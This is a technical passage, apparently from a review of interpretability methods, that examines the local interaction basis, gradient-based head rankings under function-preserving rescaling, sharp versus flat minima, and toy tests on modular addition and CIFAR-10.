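QQᵀ = P_R·R·G·Rᵀ·P_Rᵀ = I

So Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Any stretching or shearing in R has disappeared. The later features are the same functions of the input as before, so the Jacobians change from J to JQᵀ, and M changes to QMQᵀ. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as M, and its eigenvectors turn along with the activations. The new rotation is V_R = VQᵀ, up to the signs of its rows, and the final features are

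Λ^½ V_R (Qh̃) = Λ^½ VQᵀQh̃ = Λ^½ Vh̃

which are the original ones. If G does not have full rank, the same argument applies within the subspace that the activations span.

K-FAC has a related property. Its training updates do not depend on such changes to a layer's activations, before or after the nonlinearity, an earlier result that Grosse and Martens (2016) recall in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*.

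The proof needs the eigenvalues of M to be distinct. If two are equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so LIB can return any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane. This happens, for example, if the activations are white and the next layer doubles each of them.

Nearly equal eigenvalues are also a problem, because estimates of M contain noise. If the eigenvalues are 1.01 and 1, an error of 0.01 in the off-diagonal entries turns the axes by about 32 degrees. Two datasets from the same source could then give noticeably different features for the same network.

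### Nonlinear layers

With a ReLU or an attention pattern, the Jacobian changes from input to input, so there may be no single basis that suits every input. The singular vectors of one Jacobian give the sparsest interactions for that data point. LIB stacks the Jacobians of all data points into one tall matrix and uses the singular vectors of that matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues based this method on a similar procedure for arrays with more than two dimensions. They present it as a guess and say they have not proved that it gives the sparsest interactions.

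A small example shows that it sometimes doesn't. Suppose h₁ and h₂ follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the network's outputs are

p₁ = ReLU(h₁),  p₂ = ReLU(h₂)

There are two interactions on the original axes. The principal directions of the activations are h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, with variances of 1.5 and 0.5. Each ReLU is on for half of the data, so the average of JᵀJ in the original coordinates is half the identity matrix. In whitened coordinates, M is diagonal with entries 0.75 and 0.25, so step 5 doesn't rotate the basis further. LIB returns h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ as its features, and the output basis is p₁ + p₂ and p₁ − p₂.

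When both neurons are on, the sum feature affects only the sum output, and the difference feature affects only the difference output. On the third of inputs where exactly one neuron is on, both features affect both outputs, so LIB has turned two interactions into four. LIB could not keep the original axes because its features are always uncorrelated over the data, and h₁ and h₂ are correlated.

### The global variant

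The global interaction basis (GIB) is closer to the original proposal than LIB is. It follows the same steps, except that step 4 takes the derivatives of the final layer's features instead of the next layer's. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the two versions gave similar results on the networks where they tried both, and they chose LIB because it takes less computation.

In each layer's original coordinates, and apart from the dropped directions, LIB computes M as the average of JᵀM′J over the data. Here J is the Jacobian to the next layer, and M′ is the next layer's matrix, which is already an average over the data. GIB instead multiplies all the Jacobians for each data point and averages only at the end. LIB thus assumes that the Jacobians of successive layers vary independently. In a linear network the Jacobians are constant, so LIB and GIB agree exactly.

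The global interaction basis (GIB) and the local interaction basis (LIB) can differ when neurons switch on and off. Suppose an activation with variance 1 passes through two steps. Each step has a derivative of 1 on half of the data and 0 on the other half, and the two derivatives are never both 1 on the same input. The activation then has no first-order effect on the output, so its eigenvalue in GIB is 0 and GIB drops it. LIB multiplies ½ by ½, gets an eigenvalue of ¼, and keeps a feature with a standard deviation of ½.

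### Biases, normalization and token positions

The algorithm needs each layer to be a function of the previous layer that maps zero to zero. A bias breaks the second condition, so Bushnaq and colleagues again treat biases as weights on an extra entry that always equals 1. This also makes centering a matrix multiplication, since subtracting a mean is the same as subtracting a multiple of the constant entry. LIB keeps the constant entry separate from all rotations.

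To write a transformer as a single chain, Bushnaq and colleagues include the residual stream in the activations at every stage. Where a component works in parallel with the stream, they join its activations and the stream's into one list. All information from earlier stages then has to pass through the activations in the graph.

Treated as a single step, LayerNorm would add many links to the graph, because each entry of the residual stream affects the variance, and the variance affects every output. In GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 entries, that step could have 768² = 589,824 links. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split LayerNorm into two steps. The first computes the variance and adds it to the stream as a separate feature, which LIB leaves out of its rotations. The second uses it to normalize the other entries. If each entry otherwise affects only itself, the two steps together have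 about 4 × 768 = 3,072 links.

When a network processes text, each activation also has a token position. In steps 1 to 3, LIB treats each token as a separate data point, so all positions share one basis. Attention lets a token affect every later one, so for the Jacobians LIB sums JᵀJ over all pairs of input and output positions. This requires a separate gradient calculation for each output feature at each output position.

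To reduce this computation, Bushnaq and colleagues use random signs. Suppose the derivatives at two output positions are 3 and 4, and the algorithm needs the sum of their squares, 25. Multiply each by a random +1 or −1, add them, and square the result. Equal signs give 7² = 49 and opposite signs give 1² = 1, so the average is 25. The sum of the signed outputs takes only one gradient calculation, however many positions there are. For M, one set of signs is exact in feed-forward layers, where tokens do not interact. In attention layers it adds noise, but they found this noise was small compared with the error from using a limited dataset. They used one set per data point in all experiments, since additional data points reduce both kinds of error. Using random signs for the output features too made the error large, so they computed the sum over those features in full.

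### Edges from integrated gradients

The basis supplies the nodes of the interaction graph, and the edges show how strongly each feature affects each feature in the next layer. A simple measure of this effect is the feature's value times the derivative of the next-layer feature with respect to that feature, but this can count the same effect twice. For example, if F = h₁·h₂ with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, the output is 6, but this measure gives each input a contribution of 6, for a total of 12.

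Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the derivative while all the activations of the layer grow together from zero to their actual values:

A_ij(x) = f_j(x) · ∫₀¹ ∂F_i/∂z_j (α·f(x)) dα

Here f(x) is the list of features in one layer for the input x, z is the point at which the derivative is taken, and F_i is the function that computes feature i of the next layer. In the example, the derivative with respect to h₁ grows from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so h₁ contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. h₂ contributes 3 × 1 = 3, and the total is 6. The contributions add up to the output whenever an input of zero gives an output of zero. This condition is one reason for the treatment of biases.

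Bushnaq and colleagues chose integrated gradients because no other method has all the properties they wanted, including consistent results when the coordinates change. For ReLU layers, the derivative stays constant as the activations grow from zero, so a single evaluation at the end replaces the integral. They found that a single evaluation also works well for GELU.

An edge E_ij is the root mean square of A_ij over the dataset. In a plain average, positive and negative contributions would cancel, so a feature contributing +1 on half of the data and −1 on the other half would appear to have no effect. For transformers, the method first adds the contributions from all input positions, then squares the total for each output position and averages. In the linear case with W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the two remaining edges are 3 and 1, the singular values of W.

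### Counting the edges that matter

Bushnaq and colleagues measure sparsity by removing edges and testing the network, because nearly all edges in a real network are at least slightly above zero and counting the nonzero ones would not work. To remove the edge from feature j to feature i, they run the layer with feature j set to zero and keep only the resulting value of feature i. They take all the other features in i's layer from a normal run and pass the combined activations through the rest of the network. LIB centers the activations, so setting a feature to zero sets it to its average value. When they remove many edges at once, features in the next layer can lose different sets of inputs, and each different set needs its own run.

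The researchers sort a layer's edges by size and remove as many of the smallest as they can while keeping accuracy or loss within a chosen limit. A binary search finds the number of edges needed in 10 to 20 steps. Comparing this number for LIB and PCA at the same limit shows which basis has sparser interactions.

The test depends on larger edges being more important. If a small edge matters a great deal, the search stops there and the basis appears denser than it is. Removing edges can also produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal operation, and the rest of the network may respond to them in ways unrelated to the missing edges. Both problems can affect one basis more than the other.

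### Searching for modules

Finally, Bushnaq and colleagues divide the features into modules with the Leiden algorithm, a fast method for finding groups of closely linked nodes in large graphs. The algorithm looks for a division with a high modularity score, which compares the links inside modules with the links expected if each node kept its total link strength but the links were otherwise random. Ideally, the researchers would look for modules that could be disconnected by removing only a few nodes, but they know of no efficient way to compute this.

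Bushnaq and colleagues give the algorithm log(E_ij/ε) rather than the edges themselves, following the logarithmic rule from their theory. Here ε is the smallest edge that the network needs to stay accurate, which they find by removing edges. They describe this part of the method as a proof of concept. It adds up edges, while their argument about degeneracy concerns the number of separate variables through which modules communicate.

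### What the method assumes

LIB's main assumption is that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If a layer stores two rare features in superposition in one number, LIB can return only one feature for that number, which would respond to both. More data or a better estimate of M would not help, since a basis for one dimension contains only one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that dropping the independence assumptions might also require an overcomplete basis, one with more directions than dimensions.

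Even when the features fit, LIB assumes that they are uncorrelated over the dataset, but real features can be correlated. For example, "this text is in French" and "this word has an accent" would often occur together. If each has its own direction, LIB will mix them.

LIB also assumes that linear dependencies among activations and among Jacobians are the main sources of degeneracy, so it does not remove the extra freedom that comes from synchronized neurons. Because it computes every average on one dataset, it discards any direction the network never uses on that dataset, even if the network would use it on other inputs.

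## Experiments that change the weights and keep the function

Bushnaq and colleagues proved that LIB finds the same features after any invertible linear change to a layer's activations. Most other quantities that people compute from a network's weights have no such proof, but researchers can test them by changing a trained model's weights along a reparameterization symmetry, checking that the outputs stay the same, and seeing whether the quantity changes.

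### Gradient scores for attention heads

In November 2026, Kim ran this test on gradient scores. Researchers often rank the parts of a network by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, assuming that parts with larger gradients matter more. They may then use the ranking to choose which attention heads to remove to make the model smaller.

Kim multiplied a head's query matrix by a positive number c and divided its key matrix by c, which leaves the head's output the same. This divides the gradient for the query matrix by c and multiplies the gradient for the key matrix by c. Each head can have its own c, and the same rescaling works for the value and output matrices.

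The audits cover four text classifiers (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) on tasks from the GLUE language benchmark, a vision transformer, two sizes of GPT-2, and TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). They also cover six LoRA adapters, which are pairs of small matrices that fine-tune a larger model. Before comparing any gradients, Kim checked the predictions and the logits, the raw scores a model uses to pick its answer. No classifier's predictions changed. The largest change in any logit was 0.006, in GPT-2 medium. In one layer of GPT-2 large, rounding errors changed 0.05% of the next-token predictions.

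The main experiment consists of 66 audits, each of one layer of a text classifier and one pair of matrices. Kim assigned each of the 12 heads in the layer a scale between 0.125 and 10, then compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after the change. In the median audit, one of the three was the same, an overlap of 1/3. Two random sets of three heads out of 12 would overlap by 1/4 on average, so the agreement was barely better than chance.

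Some privacy-preserving training methods shrink an example's gradient if it exceeds a size limit. In the median audit, rescaling the weights without changing the network's function moved the gradients of 20.8% of the examples across that limit.

### Why any ranking is possible

Kim also proved that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads. Let g_Q and g_K be the sizes of a head's query and key gradients, and let S be their combined size. After rescaling by c,

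S(c)² = g_Q²/c² + c²·g_K²

Under this rescaling, S² has a minimum of 2·g_Q·g_K but no maximum. Suppose that both gradients have size 1 in one head and size 3 in another, so S² is 2 for the first and 18 for the second. If we multiply the first head's query matrix by 0.2 and its key matrix by 5, its gradients become 5 and 0.2. Its S² rises to 25.04, so it now ranks above the second head.

We can put any number of heads in any order by choosing target scores above every head's minimum and solving for each head's scale c. The proof requires only that both gradients of every head are nonzero. Kim used this procedure to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads in one DistilBERT layer, with scales between 0.159 and 4.53, without changing any prediction.

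### Two pruned versions of one model

An ELECTRA model classified the sentiment of film reviews with 95.18% accuracy. Kim pruned the 22 of its 144 heads with the smallest gradients, which reduced its accuracy to 50.92%, close to guessing. Kim also rescaled the query and key matrices of the unpruned model, which left its predictions unchanged. Pruning this rescaled version by the same rule reduced its accuracy only to 94.84%.

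The two sets of pruned heads shared 18 heads and differed in four. The ranking from the original weights removed all 12 heads in the last layer, while the ranking from the rescaled weights kept two of them. The rescaled weights gave the better result here, so the weights that training produced are not necessarily the right ones for ranking heads.

This was the largest accuracy gap among 14 such audits, even though none of the others compared more similar sets of heads. The size of the gap therefore depends more on which heads differ than on how many do.

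Kim also varied the range of the scales. In the table, the overlap is the average over 324 DistilBERT audits. The accuracy gap comes from a RoBERTa model that detects paraphrases, after pruning the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients.

| Range of scales | Overlap of the top three heads | Accuracy gap after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.787 | 17.89 points |
| 0.25 to 4 | 0.605 | 18.38 points |
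| 0.125 to 10 | 0.512 | 19.85 points |

Most of the accuracy gap already appears at the smallest range. On film reviews, however, RoBERTa's accuracy gap stayed below one point, even though the pruned heads differed.

### Scores that do not change

Gradients with respect to the input stay the same when the weights change but the function doesn't, because they depend only on the function. Kim confirmed this with pixel gradients for 32 images in the vision transformer. These gradients show which pixels affect the answer, but not which heads matter.

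Rescaling the weights also doesn't affect a head's score if the score measures how the loss responds to a gate that multiplies the head's whole output, because rescaling leaves that output unchanged. Kim notes that Michel and colleagues ranked heads this way in 2019, so the results for raw gradients do not apply to their method.

Kim tested three remedies for raw gradients:

- Balancing rescales each pair of matrices to equal norms before computing the gradients.
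- Path normalization multiplies the size of each matrix's gradient by the norm of the matrix, so that the factors of c cancel.
- Function-space ablation removes a head and measures how much the logits change, which takes one run of the model per head.

With each of them, the top three heads were the same before and after rescaling in all 66 audits.

Balancing and path normalization correct only for multiplying a matrix by a number. The weights of a query-key pair of width 64 without RoPE can change along 4,096 dimensions without changing the function. Of these, 2,016 are rotations, which do not change the size of a head's gradient. The other 2,080 can change it, and balancing the norms corrects for only one of them.

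Kim's quotient score removes the rest of this freedom. For a product of two matrices BA, let D_A and D_B be the gradients with respect to A and B, and let P = BᵀB, Q = AAᵀ and Ψ = D_A·Aᵀ. The score I is defined by

I² = tr(P⁻¹D_A D_Aᵀ) + tr(Q⁻¹D_BᵀD_B) − tr(Q⁻¹ΨᵀP⁻¹Ψ)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In y = a·b·x, let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. The gradients for a and b are then bg and ag. Each of the three terms equals g², so the score is the size of g, which is the same for (2, 3) and (6, 1).

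Kim proved that the score stays the same under any invertible change of the internal axes, provided that both matrices have full rank and affect the loss only through their product. Query-key pairs with RoPE do not meet these conditions. The score is a single number for the whole product, so it cannot rank the axes inside a head.

A score that rescaling does not change may still be a poor guide to pruning. After balancing, pruning removed the same heads from both versions of ELECTRA, but Kim points out that removing them can still reduce accuracy.

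### Sharp and flat minima

The curvature of the loss can also differ between weights that compute the same function. Many researchers have suggested that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones, where the loss rises steeply. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that we can make a ReLU network's minimum as sharp as we like without changing the network's function.

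The method multiplies the weights of one layer by α and divides those of the next by α. This divides the Hessian entries for pairs of weights in the first layer by α² and multiplies those for pairs in the second by α². In y = a·b·x, rescaling (a, b) from (2, 3) to (60, 0.1) raises the nonzero eigenvalue 2m(a² + b²) from 26m to about 7,200m. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. The number of nonzero eigenvalues that might stay small is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer.

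Measuring flatness by volume does not help. In the example, the weights with nearly the minimum loss form an infinitely long band around the curve ab = 6. Dinh and colleagues proved that the corresponding region has infinite volume for every nonconstant ReLU network with one hidden layer, so all their minima are equally flat by this measure. The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids this problem because it measures volume only inside a small ball.

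*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) argues in partial reply that rescaling can make a flat minimum sharp but cannot make every sharp minimum flat, because it multiplies all the curvatures within a layer by the same factor and so preserves their ratios. In the small example, the eigenvalue cannot fall below 24m, its value when a and b are equal. But each ReLU neuron can be rescaled separately, which changes the curvature ratios between neurons in the same layer. Separate rescaling preserves only the ratios among a single neuron's incoming weights, or among its outgoing weights.

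### Changing the metric along with the weights

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, argue that the inconsistency comes from leaving out the metric, the rule that gives the length of a step in weight space, and not from the Hessian itself. The metric is easy to forget because its matrix G is the identity under ordinary distance.

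In their example, the loss is θ² and its curvature is 2. If we write ψ = 3θ, the loss becomes ψ²/9, with a curvature of 2/9. But a step of 1 in θ is a step of 3 in ψ, so the metric has to change from 1 to 1/9 to keep the step's length the same. Dividing the curvature by the metric gives 2 in both cases.

The general method replaces the Hessian H with G⁻¹H. At a minimum of the loss, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H are the same in all coordinates, and the Jacobian of the coordinate change maps the old eigenvectors to the new ones. The trained weights are always a minimum of the behavioral loss, so this result applies to them.

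Kristiadi and colleagues also show that leaving out the metric can make a Bayesian comparison favor one of two networks that compute the same function. They trained a network and estimated the logarithm of its marginal likelihood, the average probability that a Bayesian model gives to the data. When they rewrote the network with weight normalization, which stores the length and direction of each weight vector separately, the estimate fell from −212.7 to −227.1. This difference favors the first version by a factor of more than a million. Part of the difference arises because weight normalization adds parameters.

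Their argument concerns one network described in two coordinate systems, and they leave symmetries to future work. The weights (2, 3) and (6, 1) are two different points in the same space. If we use ordinary distance at (2, 3) and carry that metric along to (6, 1), the eigenvalue is 26m at both points. If we start with ordinary distance at (6, 1) and carry it to (2, 3), the eigenvalue is 74m at both. Their argument doesn't determine which network to start from.

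We could instead choose a metric that rescaling leaves unchanged. Shirodkar notes that, for ReLU networks, a metric based on the logarithms of the layers' norms has this property, but ordinary distance does not. In y = a·b·x, this means measuring relative changes in a and b. The eigenvalue is then 144m for both networks.

The Fisher matrix is a common choice of metric because it adjusts automatically when the coordinates change, but it cannot rank the directions that are not flat if the behavioral loss is a KL divergence. The Hessian of that loss is the Fisher matrix itself, so dividing one by the other would give all of those directions an eigenvalue of 1. The Fisher matrix of a network with surplus parameters also has zero eigenvalues, so it is not a valid metric without a correction.

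### Hessian eigenvectors as parts of a mechanism

Some researchers might hope to read the Hessian's eigenvectors as the parts of a mechanism, with the steepest directions as the most important parts. In the small example, these directions depend on both the weights and the metric:

| Direction, as changes in (a, b) | Network (2, 3) | Network (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest, ordinary distance | (3, 2) | (1, 6) |
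| Steepest, relative changes | (2, 3) | (6, 1) |
| Free | (2, −3) | (6, −1) |

When weight changes are measured by ordinary distance, the steepest direction mostly changes the first layer in one network and the second layer in the other. When they are measured relative to each weight's size, the steepest direction raises both weights by the same percentage in both networks. Anyone who interprets steep eigenvectors therefore has to choose a metric and justify it.

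The free direction is the same for every metric, because G⁻¹H and H send the same vectors to zero. Both networks also have the same number of zero eigenvalues. The Hessian is thus more reliable for finding what a network does not use than for dividing the rest into parts.

In real networks, finding unused directions requires a threshold on the eigenvalues, and rescaling a ReLU network can move an eigenvalue across it.

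### Imbalance in ordinary models

Kim describes the widest range of scales, 0.125 to 10, as a deliberate stress test. To see how unbalanced ordinary models are, Kim compared the norms of paired matrices in eight public text and vision models. Balancing the pairs would take scales between 0.837 and 1.077. The largest ratio between the norms was 1.19 for query-key pairs and 1.43 for value-output pairs. Fine-tuning DistilBERT for three epochs barely changed the imbalance.

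Training tends to keep the pairs nearly balanced. Weight decay pushes the two norms toward equality, and gradient descent with very small steps preserves the difference between the squared norms, so pairs that start out small and balanced stay balanced. Adam does not preserve this difference exactly, and Shirodkar argues that it makes the weights drift along symmetry directions.

Even Kim's smallest range, 0.5 to 2, is much wider than the imbalance in these models, so the large accuracy gaps probably overstate the problem for a model that nobody has rescaled.

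Kim tested the effect of natural imbalance by pruning 28 low-gradient heads from the RoBERTa paraphrase model, both with the original weights and after balancing them. The pruning took four rounds, and Kim recomputed the gradients each time. Accuracy after pruning was 89.22% with the original weights and 88.24% with the balanced ones, a difference of four out of 408 sentence pairs. Balancing alone changed which heads Kim pruned but had little effect on accuracy.

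Compression tools can change the weights more. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits. Kim lists methods that, before quantizing, equalize the weight ranges of neighboring layers or move scale from activations into weights. Another method rotates the activations before deleting some of their dimensions. Shirodkar adds three quantization methods, QuaRot, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, that use the freedom to rotate the axes inside attention heads.

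All these steps preserve the function until the rounding or deletion begins. Rotating a head's axes does not change the size of its gradient, but an explanation of individual axes may not apply to the compressed model. Kim chose the scales in the audits rather than taking them from these tools, so the audits do not measure how much compression changes a ranking in practice.

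## Tests of the local interaction basis on toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested LIB on two small networks, a transformer that does modular addition and a fully connected network that classifies photographs. They trained five copies of each from different random seeds. They compared LIB with PCA, which is LIB's first step, so any difference comes from LIB's use of the Jacobians.

### How a network adds on a circle

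The transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Researchers often use this task because they know a good deal about what trained networks compute. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer and found that it places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a sits at the angle wa. To add a and b, the network does the following:

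1. The embedding, which turns each number into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices compute

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

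4. The network adds up these cosines for several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

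To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. The output matrices read from almost only ten directions in the feed-forward layer's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it from nearly zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the transformers Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies.

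Researchers disagree about step 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the procedure above the clock. They found that a transformer with constant attention uses another procedure, the pizza, which averages the two points as vectors. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction gives the sum. The score is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c)), which is small when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined 703 trained networks and concluded that transformers with ordinary attention add vectors too. They found the same pattern in a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock example.

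Both sides agree that the network places numbers on circles at a few frequencies and that the scores peak at the correct sum. How the neurons divide the work is less fixed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in two-layer networks each neuron carries a single frequency and gives a noisy signal. Neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel when their signals are added.

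A good basis should therefore turn the many neurons that share a frequency into about two features, a cosine and a sine. Features of different frequencies should interact little, at least until the output adds them up.

### Modular addition: which features matter

Bushnaq and colleagues copied the architecture of Nanda and colleagues, which has a residual stream of width 128, four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no LayerNorm. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums to train the networks and to compute the LIB and PCA bases. All five networks also reached 100% accuracy on the other sums.

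They first looked for features that vary but have no use. For each network they drew the interaction graph and inspected the first 25 features between the attention and feed-forward layers, counting a feature as apparently irrelevant if edges led into it but none led out. They report 14 such features for PCA and 3 for LIB, out of 125 inspected in each basis, though their list of the PCA features has 15 entries. Six of those 15 come from one network, seed 4. Without that network, nine PCA features and two LIB features remain.

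They counted by eye and expect some false positives. LIB also has an advantage by design because it ranks features by their effect on the next layer, so a direction with no effect should rarely appear among its first 25. Still, the result shows that these networks carry leftover directions in the residual stream with enough variance to rank high in PCA, and that LIB keeps most of them out of its top features.

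In the layer just before the output matrix, PCA kept irrelevant features in all five networks and LIB kept none. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as partly trivial, because one could run PCA after the matrix instead.

### Modular addition: one frequency per feature

Any activation in this network is a function of the two inputs, so a Fourier transform can split it into waves of different frequencies. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a feature as single-frequency if one wave explained more than 90% of its variance. They checked the ten highest-ranked features in each layer.

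| Basis | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

The two bases tie in three networks, PCA does slightly better in seed 0, and LIB does much better in seed 4. Bushnaq and colleagues treat seed 4 as an outlier and conclude that LIB features are not clearly easier to interpret by this measure.

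PCA also does well on this task. Zhong and colleagues, whose networks add modulo 59, found that the first two principal components of the embedding usually show a circle. In a transformer with ordinary attention, keeping only the first six components, which contain three circles, left the accuracy at 100%. PCA can separate waves of different frequencies because they are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, as long as their variances differ. If two frequencies have nearly the same variance, PCA may mix them, and LIB can then separate them only if they differ in their effect on the next layer. This could explain seed 4, although Bushnaq and colleagues don't report the cause.

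### Modular addition: edges and modules

Bushnaq and colleagues next removed the weakest edges of each graph as long as accuracy stayed above 99.9%. Across the attention layer, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in all five networks. Across the feed-forward layer, it needed fewer in three and more in two. If neither basis were better, LIB would win all five comparisons by chance about once in 32 tries, so the attention result is probably real, but the feed-forward result is little evidence for either basis.

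For seed 0, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the feed-forward layer, out of 128 × 128 = 16,384 possible edges in each case. The global variant needed 131 and 82. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed whole features instead of edges, LIB usually needed slightly fewer features than PCA, but the difference varied a lot between seeds.

The interaction graph in the paper's main text looks close to ideal. The strongest frequencies are 49, 38 and 36, and the clustering algorithm places them mostly in separate modules. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this network because it was the simplest of the five. They also tuned the clustering for it by lowering the setting that controls how finely the algorithm divides the graph from 1 to 0.5. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that their clustering method is not reliable.

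The researchers could see that 0.5 was a good setting because they already knew that the modules should match the frequencies. They would not have this check when tuning on a network whose algorithm nobody knows.

### Image classification: sparser interactions

The other test used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons and classified 46.6% to 48.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 41% for a linear classifier on the pixels. Bushnaq and colleagues expect such networks to rely on rough cues like hue and brightness rather than shapes.

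This time the researchers removed edges as long as accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of neighboring layers in all five networks. In the network they describe in detail, about 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough, out of 600 possible edges between the last hidden layer and the ten outputs and more than 180,000 between the pixels and the first hidden layer.

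One of these three comparisons favors LIB by design. The network has three weight matrices but applies ReLUs only twice, so one of the three steps between recorded layers is linear, whether activations are recorded before or after the ReLUs. Across a linear step, LIB links each feature to exactly one feature in the next layer, as it does in fully linear networks, while PCA generally doesn't. The other two steps contain a ReLU, so LIB's advantage there is an experimental finding, and the most consistent result in its favor from either experiment.

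### The animal-versus-vehicle direction

In the graph of the CIFAR-10 network, a path of thick edges runs from the pixels to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the features along it separate animals from vehicles. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists six animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four vehicle classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck), not the five of each that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. A classifier that always answered "animal" would therefore be right 60% of the time.

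They measured the separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen animal image scores higher than a randomly chosen vehicle image. A value of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Adding up the network's output probabilities for each group gave an AUROC of 0.946 and an accuracy of 88.2%. A single LIB direction in the final layer gave an AUROC of 0.932. LIB concentrated the distinction in one direction in each layer, including the input pixels, while PCA spread it over several.

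LIB starts from the principal components of the output, so the LIB and PCA bases are the same in the output layer. If the activations are recorded after the ReLUs, as in the paper's equations, the map from the second hidden layer to the output is linear. LIB's features in the second hidden layer are then the principal components of the output, traced back through one matrix. So LIB finds an animal direction there because animals versus vehicles is already a main axis of the output. LIB's main achievement is following this axis back through two ReLU layers to the pixels, which PCA can't do because it treats each layer separately.

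The animal-or-vehicle label explains only 54% of the variance of the LIB feature. Bushnaq and colleagues ask whether the rest is noise or a sign that the feature has another function. The 54% figure alone is not evidence of another function. If the two groups formed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.932 would mean that the label explains about 52% of the variance, which is close to what they found.

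### Correcting the feature with the true label

To test whether the feature represents animals versus vehicles, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced its value on each image with its average over all images in the same group, based on the image's true label. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. They take this as evidence that the feature does represent this distinction.

The increase comes from the label, which the network normally doesn't have. Without help, the network gets the group (animal or vehicle) right on 88.2% of images and the exact class right on 47.6%. When it gets the class right, it nearly always gets the group right too, so it finds the right class for about 47.6 / 88.2 = 54.0% of the images whose group it gets right. If it did equally well on the remaining images once told their group, its accuracy would be 54.0%. The measured 54.6% is therefore about what any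 perfect hint about the group would give.

The experiment still shows that the feature strongly influences the network's choice between animals and vehicles, since otherwise the hint would have had no effect. Replacing the feature's value also removed all its variation within each group without net harm, so that variation probably matters little for telling a cat from a dog or a ship from a truck.

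But the experiment can't show that the network uses the feature to represent animals. Suppose the feature measured how blue the background is, and the network treated blue as a sign of a vehicle. Setting the feature to its vehicle average for every vehicle would improve accuracy in the same way. The experiment also doesn't favor LIB over PCA, because Bushnaq and colleagues report no such correction for the PCA directions.

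A fairer version would use the network's prediction of the group instead of the true label. This adds no outside information, so accuracy should stay near 47.6% if the remaining variation is noise and fall if the network uses that variation for something else.

### How much the two tests can establish

Bushnaq and colleagues' counts show that a few apparently irrelevant features remain in LIB's basis for the modular addition networks, and that the interactions across the feed-forward layer are no sparser on the whole. They overstate these results in their summary of the work, where they write that LIB's basis for the toy models contains only computationally relevant features and interacts more sparsely.

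The algorithm that networks learn for modular addition is only partly known. The frequencies are certain enough to check whether a feature mixes them, but researchers disagree about how the network combines the two numbers, so they don't know exactly which edges the correct graph should have. No algorithm is known for the CIFAR-10 networks. The animal direction is a plausible interpretation of one feature, but the network it comes from misclassifies more than half of its images.

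The task also suits LIB's assumptions unusually well. Five frequencies need about ten directions, far fewer than the 128 available, so superposition is unnecessary. The waves are also uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, as LIB requires of its features. Failure on this task would therefore have been strong evidence against LIB, but its success doesn't show how it performs when a layer has more features than dimensions.

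A comparison with PCA alone can't show whether LIB is a good basis in absolute terms. In Nanda and colleagues' network, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in each of 433 of the 512 feed-forward neurons, so even raw neurons can do well on a test for single frequencies. Bushnaq and colleagues also found sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret than LIB's, but this was a subjective impression, and they did not include the autoencoder features in their measurements.

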